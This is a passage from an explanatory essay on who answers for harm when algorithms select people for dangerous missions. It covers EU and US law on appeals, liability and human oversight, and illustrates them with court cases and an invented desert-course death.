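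The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can oversee it properly. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and the act names automation bias as something they should be aware of. The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell applicants that it is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

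Under *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, an applicant who suffers a significant adverse effect can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that the GDPR applies first and Article 86 covers the cases it misses. Those cases probably include most selections in which a board makes the final choice. Article 86 does not give applicants a right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

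The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The lawmakers' reasons were that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

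If a developer puts a recruitment program on the market before December 2027, the act will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption applies to each type and model, so an employer could install a new copy in 2029 and still have no obligations under these rules. The exemption has no end date for private employers, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

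According to the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 has applied since August 2026 with the rest of Chapter IX, and only the first three sections of Chapter III are postponed. Those sections include the rule that makes a system "high-risk". An applicant could argue that she already has a right to an explanation because recruitment is on the list, and an employer could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027. The employer's reading may well be stronger, but no court appears to have decided the question.

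Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned employers from using AI to recognise emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A civilian employer therefore could not copy the parts of the Pentagon's lie-detection research that looked for emotion in an applicant's face or voice. An army might be able to, because the act does not apply to it in the same way.

### The military exclusion

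The AI Act does not apply to systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor (*Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and public international law is the more suitable framework for military activities. That makes sense for weapons, since international law has detailed rules on whom an army may attack. It has very little on how an army should choose among its own soldiers, so the second reason does not explain why a soldier should have fewer rights against a personnel program than a bank clerk has.

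The boundary is also hard to draw. According to a critique on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which could create legal uncertainty. The word "exclusively" adds to the problem. A company that sells the same recruitment software to banks and to an army must follow the rules when it sells to the banks, but the army can argue that its own use is exclusively military. It is also unclear whether hiring a cook for a barracks counts as a military purpose.

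### Whom the European rules cover

A civilian astronaut who applies to a private space company in the EU can rely on both the GDPR and, once its rules apply, the AI Act. Someone who applies to the European Space Agency is in a weaker position. The agency is an intergovernmental organisation, not an EU body, and has legal immunities and its own data protection rules. The applicant would have to use the agency's internal procedures and might not be able to enforce Article 22 of the GDPR in a national court.

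The *firefighter* has the best coverage. A city fire service that uses a model to recruit people, or to assign them to a hazardous-materials team according to their traits, is using AI for a purpose listed in the act. The GDPR applies as well. Firefighters in Paris belong to a brigade of the French army, but the act's military exclusion depends on what a tool is used for, not on who uses it. A tool for choosing who fights fires in apartment blocks should therefore still fall under the act, although the army might dispute this.

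A *trial volunteer* has strong rights under the GDPR because screening relies on health data. The AI Act adds less, because volunteers are not applying for a job and screening for research is not on the Annex III list. A risk calculator might count as a medical device and so become high-risk in 2028, but Article 86 would not apply to it. This is probably the least worrying of the four gaps, since a volunteer who distrusts the score can withdraw.

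The *soldier*, who often can't leave, has the least protection. The AI Act excludes purely military systems, and the GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law. Soldiers may still have some rights. In a 2021 case about a Slovenian soldier's working hours, the Court of Justice held that EU employment law can cover soldiers' routine duties but not actual operations or operational training. By analogy, the GDPR may apply when an army scores people for a desk job but not when it picks them for a patrol. EU law is therefore likely to protect soldiers least on the most dangerous missions, though national law can give them more protection.

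### The White House memorandum on high-impact AI

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The closest thing for federal decisions is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets rules for how agencies manage "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to employment. An agency can't avoid the rules merely by having a person sign off, since the AI's output can still be a principal basis for that person's decision.

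Agencies had a year to adopt a set of minimum practices. They must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must also give people affected by its decisions timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". An agency may use its existing appeals process. The memorandum doesn't set a deadline for the review or require the agency to suspend the decision until the review is over.

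An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Small pilot projects can also be exempt from the minimum practices. An agency could also claim to comply because it already has an appeals process, even if that process takes a year and is no use to someone who leaves on a mission next month.

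The exclusion of national security systems matters most here, but it does not cover all military software. Federal law defines these systems to include those used for intelligence, for the command and control of military forces, or in weapons, and those that handle classified information. The definition also includes other systems critical to military missions, except those used for routine administration, such as personnel management. The Army's software for screening promotion files may therefore fall under the memorandum, but a program that assigns soldiers to a raid is much more likely to count as command and control.

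NASA has to follow the memorandum, so an astronaut applicant would be covered if an AI system, rather than an ordinary marked exam, were the principal basis for rejecting her. The same is true of a federal firefighter who works in the national forests, but not of a city firefighter or a volunteer in a private company's trial, because the memorandum binds only federal agencies.

Anyone who wants to rely on M-25-21 should first check that it is still in force. The budget office can withdraw or replace its memoranda without a vote in Congress, and M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was just over a year old.

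### Waivers, correction boards and draft appeals

A soldier contesting a bad score would probably have to use the armed forces' existing procedures for reconsidering personnel decisions. These procedures long predate selection models, and none was designed for someone who has two weeks to show that a prediction is wrong.

A *medical waiver* lets someone serve despite a condition that would normally disqualify them. It is quite a good remedy for false rejection because a doctor considers the individual and not just the diagnosis. The US military also uses waivers for deployments. If a soldier has a condition that would normally keep her at home, her unit can ask the regional command to let her deploy anyway, which may put her in danger. A healthy soldier can't use this kind of waiver to avoid a dangerous deployment.

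*Boards for the correction of military records* have wider powers. Through these civilian boards, the secretary of each US service can correct any record to fix an error or remove an injustice. A service member normally has three years from discovering the problem to apply, and the board can excuse a late application. This makes the boards well suited to correcting an unfair evaluation or a wrongful discharge, but they are far too slow for someone contesting a deployment. Congress requires them to finish 90 per cent of cases within 10 months and the rest within 18, whereas an Army deployment often lasts about nine months. If a soldier dies, the heirs can also apply to have the record corrected.

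Draft appeals come closest to what a conscript needs. Under the Selective Service System's plans for a future draft, a man who passes his examination would have 10 days to claim an exemption or a postponement. A local board would decide the claim, and he could appeal to a district board and in some cases to a national one. During the Vietnam War, the regulations cancelled any induction order that a local board issued while an appeal was pending, so a pending appeal delayed induction.

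That protection did not extend to the courts. In 1967 Congress barred judges from reviewing a man's classification until he had responded to his induction order, and then only as a defence to a criminal charge. He could refuse induction and risk prison to get a hearing, or enter the army and try to get out. Russian law, by contrast, has suspended the decision until a court rules, but the bill of March 2026 would make that suspension optional.

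American courts have also been unwilling to interfere once someone is serving in the military. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Supreme Court refused to review the duties the Army had given a drafted doctor, and observed that "judges are not given the task of running the Army". In 2022 the court let the Navy consider vaccination when deciding where to send a group of SEALs who had refused the COVID-19 vaccine. The order gave no reasons, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that judges should defer to the military on such decisions. A soldier who believes that a model has wrongly picked him for a mission is therefore unlikely to persuade a court to block the assignment before he leaves.

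### A wrong record, a wrong prediction and an unjust rule

People who say that a score is unfair may mean quite different things, and they need different evidence to prove them.

If the record is wrong, the person needs to see the data. The proof is usually a document, such as a logbook or a hospital letter, and a clerk can correct the mistake in a day. The 2025 judgment separates access to the data from the right to an explanation, because the GDPR lets people check their data without knowing anything about the model. A fast procedure should deal with these cases first, since they are the easiest to fix and leaving them uncorrected is the least excusable.

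A wrong prediction is harder to challenge, because all the data behind it may be correct. Nobody can prove before a mission that they would fail on it. They can, however, show that the model lacked an important fact or has performed badly for people like them, or get an assessment from someone who hasn't seen the score. To do that, they need a list of the inputs, the model's error rates and the uncertainty range around their own score.

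A reviewer also shouldn't start by presuming that the score is right. In the example of a thousand applicants, 180 of the 260 people whom the model flagged as suitable would have failed. One of those 260 might have suspect motives for saying that he was unsuitable, but if the reviewer knew nothing else about him, there would be a 69 per cent chance that he was right.

Someone who challenges the *rule* may accept both the data and the prediction. A 30-year-old on the liver transplant list could have had an accurate forecast of her survival over five years and still have objected that the rule ignored later years. She would have needed to know how patients of different ages had fared and what alternatives the designers had rejected, which she couldn't have learned from an explanation of her own score. She would also have needed a body with the power to change the rule, because a reviewer without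 that power could only have moved her up the list by moving someone else down.

Such challenges work better as complaints on behalf of a group. Sweden's ombudsman found that two questions about conscripts' attitudes were unlawful for everyone who had to answer them, and patient organisations argued against the liver score's time horizon. Group complaints can take years, and the person who complains first may not benefit. Individual appeals can't replace them but can provide evidence, since 50 appeals about the same cut-off are a fairly clear sign that someone should examine it.

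### Why irreversible decisions should wait

A bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan can apologise, lend the money and perhaps pay compensation. But if an army wrongly sends someone to the front, he may be dead by the time his appeal succeeds a year later, and any damages can then go only to his family. The case for suspending a deployment until the appeal is decided depends on how likely the hearing is to come too late.

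Suppose that an appeal has a probability *q* of being justified, and that the person has a probability *d* of dying before anyone hears it. If a wrongful death does harm *H* and holding the person back does harm *C*, waiting is the better choice when

*qdH* > *C*.

If one appeal in five is justified and the chance of death before the hearing is 2 per cent, *qd* is 0.004. Waiting is better if a wrongful death is more than 250 times as bad as holding one person back. For a delay of ten days in an ordinary rotation, that condition seems easy to meet. If 100 people appealed on those terms but had to leave before their hearings, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one of the 20 with justified appeals would die before being heard.

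The calculation leaves out the risk to the person sent instead. If that risk is also 2 per cent, a suspensive appeal may not reduce the number of deaths. It does reduce them when the person held back was unfit, and so in more danger than the replacement, or was likely to endanger others. When the person held back was fit but legally exempt, the appeal makes the outcome more just because, as exemptions are meant to ensure, the risk falls on someone the state was entitled to send.

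Human rights law already applies this reasoning to asylum seekers. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights held that an asylum seeker who faces a real risk of torture or ill-treatment if removed from a country must have access to a remedy that automatically suspends the removal, because the harm could not be reversed. The case did not concern soldiers, whom a state may lawfully expose to dangers it may not impose on asylum seekers. But if a soldier claims that the state has no right to send him at all, the same argument supports hearing his appeal before he is sent.

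Urgency is the strongest objection, because it can make *C* very large. If a fire crew is one person short and people are trapped, nobody should wait for a hearing. A donated liver is usable for only hours, so an appeal about it would waste the organ. In both cases the appeal has to come earlier, when the service draws up its roster or the hospital puts the patient on the list. An emergency is a reason to act without a hearing on the day, but it does not excuse an organisation that had months to offer one and didn't.

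Keeping a mission secret does not usually require denying soldiers an appeal. Even if the destination is secret, a soldier knows about his own knee injury, and a reviewer can usually decide whether he is fit without discussing where he is going. When the secret does matter, a reviewer with a security clearance can see it and the soldier can receive a summary. This leaves him at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than if he had no hearing.

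Appeals made only to gain time lower *q*. If only one appeal in 50 is justified, a wrongful death has to be 2,500 times as bad as the delay to justify the suspension, and a commander might reasonably hesitate. But people appeal to gain time only when appeals are slow, since a ten-day appeal gains them only ten days. A state worried about abuse can therefore hire more reviewers before it removes the suspension. Faster reviews would also help people with good cases.

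### A procedure with time limits

A workable procedure could fit into the month before departure. The time limits below, in calendar days, are a proposal for people who can't simply refuse to go.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation gives notice of the selection, the data used, the main reasons and the model's error rates |
| By day 7 | The person appeals, in writing or by speaking to an official, and the selection is suspended |
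| By day 9 | A clerk corrects any plain error in the record and recalculates the score |
| By day 17 | A reviewer outside the chain of command hears the person and decides |
| By day 22 | Either side can take the case to a tribunal or court |
| By day 27 | A judge decides the case or extends the suspension |
| Day 30 | Departure |

On this timetable, most appeals would end before the person was due to leave, so they would not delay anyone. The main burden on the organisation is having to plan earlier. If the organisation misses a deadline, the person stays at home until it completes the overdue step. The suspension ends if the person misses a deadline without a good reason.

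The reviewer needs the power to order a new medical examination or a test, and should form a view of the person before seeing the score. Someone appealing against a prediction should have to show a serious reason to doubt it, not prove that it is wrong. A challenge to the rule would suspend only the challenger's selection, because otherwise one person could halt the whole call-up. A judge could suspend everyone's selection if they found the case strong enough.

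Each person would get one suspension per selection, with another only if new facts emerged. The workload looks manageable. If 1,000 of 10,000 conscripts appealed and each hearing took two hours, 40 reviewers could hear every appeal in 50 hours each. The army could also notify some reserves, but it would have to tell them honestly how likely they were to go.

In an emergency, a senior officer could override the suspension by signing a statement that lives were at immediate risk and no suitable replacement was available. The override would cover only that mission. A reviewer would then hear the appeal within 72 hours, by video if necessary, and could order the person's return. Such an order would do little for someone already on a spacecraft, so there should be no override for astronauts once the crew has a trained replacement.

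People whom a model wrongly rejects need a reason for the rejection and a reconsideration before the next round closes. They rarely need a suspension; a space agency, for example, does not have to stop a launch for them. A patient waiting for an organ is the exception. The hospital can't hold the organ, but it can review the patient's place on the list within days and use the corrected place for the next offer.

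A successful appeal should also lead the organisation to look for the same mistake in other files. When the Army's algorithm left out military intelligence officers because of the wording in their reports, inviting back only those who complained would have made little sense. If a clerk finds that a software update has dropped everyone's flying hours from before 2015, the person who appealed on day 7 may be one of hundreds affected, and some of the others may be due to leave on day 8.

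## Who answers for a death: designers, commanders and institutions

Even a fast appeal comes too late if nobody notices the error until someone has died. The family may then want an admission of fault, support for the children and an account of what happened, and they may have to ask a different person or institution for each.

*Moral blame* falls on people who did wrong and could have known better. *Legal liability* is an obligation to pay compensation or accept punishment, and a company can be liable for a defect that none of its staff could have prevented. The *duty to explain* is wider than either, since an official who did nothing wrong may still owe a family an account of how the army chose their daughter. Under US military law, relatives may have nobody to sue even when it is obvious who was to blame.

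### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He started from the old principle that we can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee its behaviour. An engineer who writes every rule meets both conditions. But if a machine changes its own rules as it gains experience, the manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, and the operator may be unable to correct it in time. When it hurts someone, perhaps nobody meets both conditions.

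In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the responsibility gap is really four gaps. In a *culpability gap*, someone is wronged but no one deserves blame. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people who used a system can't explain their conduct to those it affected, because they don't understand what the system did. In a *public accountability gap*, officials can't explain their conduct to a court or a parliament. An *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job. This last gap may matter most for dangerous missions, because an organisation can close it before anyone dies.

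Matthias's argument fits selection models only partly. An organisation can train a model, test it and leave it unchanged while it is in use. Nobody may be able to explain why a particular soldier scored 71, but the developer can measure how often the model is wrong. An organisation that has seen the error rate could hardly claim afterwards that a mistaken selection was unforeseeable. Similarly, a hospital that uses a drug known to harm one patient in 500 is responsible for using it, even though it can't predict which patient will be harmed.

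The usual reply to Matthias is that someone always chose which outcome to predict, where to set the cut-off and how to use the algorithm. Even if a cut-off of 50 per cent was only the software's default, somebody put the software into service without changing it. In their paper on explanations, Lima and colleagues describe scholars who hold that an algorithm, however complex, is a human tool whose behaviour is a collection of its designers' and users' decisions.

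This seems right about the system as a whole but less convincing about any one death. The person who chose the outcome may have had good reasons, and the person who set the cut-off may have relied on an honest but mistaken report. A series of reasonable decisions can still kill someone. There may then be no one to blame, as when an unpredictable earthquake brings down a well-built bridge, but the duty to explain the death remains.

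When several people share the choices, each may assume that an awkward case is someone else's responsibility. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) distinguishes the analyst, who knows the method and turns a request into an objective, from the decision-maker, who knows the situation and its exceptions. Its running example is a delivery route. A planner working by hand leaves some slack in the day, but an algorithm that minimises distance can remove it, along with the driver's chance to rest. The client may have wanted that, or the analyst may just have picked a familiar objective. If the analyst expects the planner to add breaks and the planner thinks the software has already allowed for them, the driver gets none.

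### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an accident despite having had little control over what the system did. The person shields the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators took much of the blame, although their instruments had misled them.

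A later case is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had apparently been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had made a serious mistake, but Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and relied on one bored person to make up for it. The person nearest to a death has often done something wrong, which makes it easy to overlook others who share responsibility.

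Protecting the person closest to a death from blame doesn't guarantee that anyone else will be held responsible. In July 2013 three British reservists died of heat illness after a selection march for special forces in Wales. The army tried two soldiers who had planned and run the march, and a court martial acquitted them in 2018. The law exempts the Crown from prosecution, so the safety regulator formally censured the Ministry of Defence instead. No court convicted anybody, although the coroner had found that neglect contributed to the deaths. No machine-learning system was involved, so any gap in responsibility came from the organisation and the law.

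### Experiments on blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) describes three experiments that tested how 1,153 US residents divide blame. In the first, a firm's AI system rejected a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient despite symptoms of a heart attack or, in some versions of the third, kidney failure. Some participants read that a doctor eventually examined Taylor and prescribed medication, while others read that Taylor died without proper care. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason for its decision, an ordinary reason, or one based on Taylor's sex or race. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved.

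An ordinary explanation barely changed how much anyone was blamed. A discriminatory explanation increased blame most for the developer and somewhat less for the user, and barely changed blame for the machine. Taylor's death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital.

The hospital's system made the same decision whether Taylor lived or died. If people judge armies the same way, an army that sends ten unfit soldiers and gets them all back will attract less blame than one that sends a single unfit soldier who dies, although the first has the worse selection process.

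How much participants blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought machines could deserve blame. Those who pointed to the machine's own role gave it about 1.8 points more blame, and those who rejected blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. The link is probably weaker than it looks, because the researchers took these attitudes from participants' explanations of the ratings they had just given. People who stressed the machine's role also blamed the developer slightly more. That is mildly reassuring, since Lima and colleagues had warned in an earlier paper that designers might use algorithms as scapegoats.

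These experiments don't test the moral crumple zone, because the "user" was always a firm or a hospital, not the clerk who clicked "approve". Edmond Awad and colleagues came closer in 2020, when they asked people about crashes in cars whose controls a human and a computer shared. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, and more on the human if both had. An officer who signs a model's bad list is in much the same position as the driver when both made mistakes.

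### Why a soldier's family may be unable to sue

Since 1946 the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the US government for its employees' negligence. The act makes an exception for wartime combat but not for training. The Supreme Court added a much wider exception in *Feres v. United States* (1950). The government keeps its immunity for injuries that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to" military service, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in a recent case. *Feres* combined a claim from the widow of a soldier who died in a barracks fire with two claims of malpractice by Army surgeons (Thomas 2025, dissenting in *Carter v. United States*).

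The court has since settled on three justifications for the rule. The relationship between the government and its forces is distinctively federal, service members and their families already receive disability and death benefits, and lawsuits would draw judges into sensitive military matters and damage discipline. The third is the most relevant to selection. If every family could challenge a commander's choice of whom to send, courts might end up reviewing the conduct of a war. But that risk is a weaker reason to bar a claim about a column missing from a spreadsheet. British law had a similar bar until Parliament lifted it in 1987, and the armed forces have continued to function since. British soldiers can now sue over negligent training, though generally not over decisions in combat.

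US courts can apply *Feres* broadly. In April 2021 Cameron Beck, an off-duty Air Force staff sergeant, was riding his motorcycle home to lunch when a civilian government employee, distracted by her phone, turned a van in front of him. He died at the scene, and she pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. Lower courts dismissed his widow's suit under *Feres*, partly because he was on base and subject to recall. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025. Justice Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, wrote that *Feres* was hard to justify but that it was for Congress to change. Justice Thomas would have taken the case, and pointed out that in *Brooks v. United States* (1949) the court had allowed a very similar claim over off-duty servicemen.

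*Brooks* therefore remains an exception for injuries unrelated to service, although courts disagree about its reach. Congress created another in 2019, when it let service members claim compensation from the military for some medical malpractice. A family might be able to claim if a military doctor had carelessly cleared someone for a mission, but a personnel office's list is not medical care. *Military sexual trauma survivors can’t sue the government*, in The War Horse, describes a bill that would allow lawsuits over sexual misconduct. According to Mohamed's *Congress, you can declare that sexual assault has no place* (2026), Congress could still have passed it in the session after the November elections. None of these exceptions would normally cover a death caused by a bad selection.

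Suing the officer personally is no easier. For ordinary negligence, a 1988 law makes the government the defendant in the officer's place, and *Feres* then blocks the claim. A claim that an officer violated the soldier's constitutional rights fails for a similar reason. In 1958 James Stanley, a master sergeant, volunteered to test protective clothing, and the Army secretly gave him LSD. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that he could not seek damages for a constitutional violation from the officials responsible, because his injury was incident to his service. Civilians can still bring some constitutional claims against federal officials, but they may soon lose them too. *Supreme Court considers whether to bar victims from suing federal agents* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in November the justices debated whether to narrow these claims further or end them, in a case about a prisoner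 whose broken tailbone went untreated.

After a soldier's death, an officer can face a court martial and the family can receive death benefits and life insurance. But the family cannot make the Army defend its selection process in court.

### Contractors who built what the government approved

*Feres* protects the government, so families often sue the manufacturer. David Boyle, the co-pilot of a Marine helicopter that crashed off the Virginia coast in 1983, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

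In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the contractor must have warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not. The Court reasoned that the government should decide how to trade safety against military effectiveness, and that contractors held liable for those decisions would raise their prices.

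A contractor therefore loses the protection if it departed from the specifications or kept quiet about a known danger. It can also lose it if officials rubber-stamped its design, because the government then made no real choice.

Courts have applied *Boyle* to systems that contain software. In *Getz v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court used it to protect the makers of an Army Chinook that crashed in Afghanistan. The families' complaints included the helicopter's computerised engine control. Another appeals court had extended the defence to maintenance services in 2003, and that extension would help a contractor who sells scores rather than a program. There appears to be no published decision about software that selects people.

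The first condition would be hard to apply to a learned model. The Army can specify which records to use and how accurate the predictions must be, but nobody specifies the thousands of weights that training produces. If the Army approved a list of inputs that left out something important, *Boyle* would probably protect the contractor. But if the fault was a pattern the model learned from the data, it is hard to say that any official chose it.

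### What Workday may owe job applicants

US law is moving in the other direction for civilian hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

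In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), a hiring discrimination case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday argued that it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin let most of the case proceed because federal discrimination law also covers an employer's "agents". She reasoned that Workday could be liable if employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program did the rejecting. This reasoning would not extend to software that only applied the employer's own criteria by rote.

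Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they would not be guilty of intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. Lin thought the law on agents was meant to close this gap. But she dismissed the claim that Workday itself had intended to discriminate.

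In May 2025 Lin let the age claim against Workday go ahead for a wider group, and when the company objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, she answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 she also let job applicants bring age claims about practices that unintentionally harm older people.

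In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law makes a vendor directly liable for its own conduct, so applicants needn't first show that an employer broke the law. In the latest ruling, in July, Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

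More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and not to allow broader class actions, arguing that the applicants had not shown that the company made hiring decisions for its customers. Lin will hold a hearing in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a translated Reuters report. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

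*Mobley* also concerns lost jobs, not deaths, and most courts hold that the main federal law against employment discrimination does not protect uniformed service members. The reasoning in *Mobley* could still influence other cases by making it harder for a contractor to claim that it only made a neutral tool when its model selects or rejects people on its own criteria.

### Product liability in the European Union

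The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, though each member state must write it into national law. The injured person, or the family, must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided they are likely. It can also order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses.

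The directive differs from *Boyle* in two ways. First, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that mandatory legal requirements caused the defect, but a customer's specification is not a legal requirement. Second, if someone else's carelessness contributed to the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount, although it may be able to recover some of it from the other party. So an officer's careless approval would not reduce what the contractor owed the family.

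A bad score may not count as a defect of this kind. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive likewise does not treat information as a product, so a contractor could argue that its model only supplied information, on which an officer then acted. The software itself is probably defective if it produces dangerous rankings when used as intended, but a court will have to decide.

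The directive covers manufacturers, importers and some sellers, but not organisations that use a product badly. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims sue those users as well. In some cases judges would have presumed that a user's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against a careless user therefore still depend on national law.

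### A death on a desert course

In this invented case, an army picks 40 of 400 soldiers for an endurance course in the desert in August. A contractor's model predicts who will finish it. The model's injury data cover broken bones and torn ligaments but not heat injuries. An officer approves all 40 names in one minute. One of the 40, who had heatstroke the previous summer and was therefore more likely to have it again, dies on the third day.

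Until that year, a medic had read the finalists' files and removed anyone with a history of heatstroke. The army's training agency dropped this check when it bought the model.

| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | An engineer had noticed that six years of desert courses showed no heat injuries, and mentioned it only to a colleague | The inputs, the tests and what the agency heard about gaps in the data |
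| Officer | The course was in August, and he had not opened a single file | He could strike off any name, but had 20 lists to sign that morning |
| Agency | The medic used to remove people who had had heatstroke, and no longer did | The outcome to predict, the cut-off, the medic's check and the officer's workload |
| Data supplier | Its records listed heat illness under a separate heading, which the order had not asked for | The contents of the file, but not its use |

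The agency seems most to blame, because it removed a working check without finding out whether the model replaced it. The engineer comes next, since one email to the agency might have been enough. The officer is also to blame for signing a review he hadn't done, even if automation bias and 20 lists help to explain it. The supplier filled the order as written. A better supplier would have queried it, but this one did not know that anyone would use the file to choose people for the desert.

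These judgements of blame don't have to add up to 100 per cent. The agency, the engineer and the officer could each have prevented the death alone, and the failure of one doesn't excuse the others. There is no responsibility gap in this case, because each of them did part of something wrong.

Adding heat injuries to the data might not have saved the trainee. The medic had kept people with earlier heatstroke off the course, so a model trained on the past records could have treated that history as harmless, a problem known as selective labels. A plain rule excluding such people would have worked better. In a legal dispute, the contractor could argue that the missing data made no difference, and the family could answer that the contractor should have tested for selective labels too.

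Under US law, *Feres* would almost certainly prevent the family from suing the Army, and the officer would also be protected from a claim for damages. The family could still sue the companies, though a claim against the data supplier would be weak. If the Army specified "injury history" without saying which injuries, it never approved leaving out heat injuries. The contractor also noticed the gap and didn't report it, so it would probably lose the protection of *Boyle* and face a negligence claim. The Army would not have to reimburse the contractor, because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that *Feres* also bars contractors from recovering what they have paid for a soldier's injury.

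But if the contractor had passed on the engineer's concern, and the Army had then approved a list that expressly left out heat injuries, *Boyle* would probably protect the contractor. The family would then have nobody to sue, even though the Army had known exactly what was missing. *Boyle* gives contractors a good reason to report such concerns, but under *Feres* the military does not have to pay damages for ignoring them.

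In the EU, if the contractor supplied the software after the new directive took effect, the family could bring a product liability claim without proving negligence. The army's approval would not be a defence, but a court would still have to settle the argument about information. A one-off data file is probably information too, so its supplier would not be liable. A company providing a continuous feed that the model needed might count as the maker of a component. If the army had built the model itself, the directive would probably not apply, because the army would not be acting commercially.

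The family might also be able to claim against the army, depending on the country. Since 2005, French courts have let soldiers seek full compensation if the state was at fault. In Germany, soldiers generally receive statutory benefits and can claim more only for intentional harm. The AI Act would not help if the model was exclusively military. But the European Convention on Human Rights requires an effective investigation when someone dies in the state's service in suspicious or unexplained circumstances, which at least gives the family a way to seek an explanation.

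### Assigning responsibility beforehand

An organisation can settle much of this before anyone leaves. It can start by having one named person sign to accept responsibility for the cut-off, including the outcome the model predicts, the score at which it selects people and the missions it may be used for. Lima and colleagues mention a similar proposal for automated weapons, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance.

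An owner without power would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they could not prevent. The role therefore needs someone senior enough to stop the use of the model, pay for more reviewers and refuse a deadline. Because military officers change posts every few years, each new owner should have to read the model's record of errors and then sign. In the desert case, the agency would have needed the owner's signature to drop the medic's check, and the owner might well have asked what would replace it.

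Documentation should show who made each choice and what they knew at the time. The most useful page may be a list of factors the model leaves out, written so that the officer approving the names can understand it. An officer approving names for a desert course in August would probably have noticed the entry "Heat injuries: none recorded". The file should also include engineers' warnings and the replies to them, the exact model version, and what the reviewer saw and for how long. Under *Boyle*, these records could decide whether a family wins its case, so they need to be stored where neither the contractor nor the army can edit them undetected.

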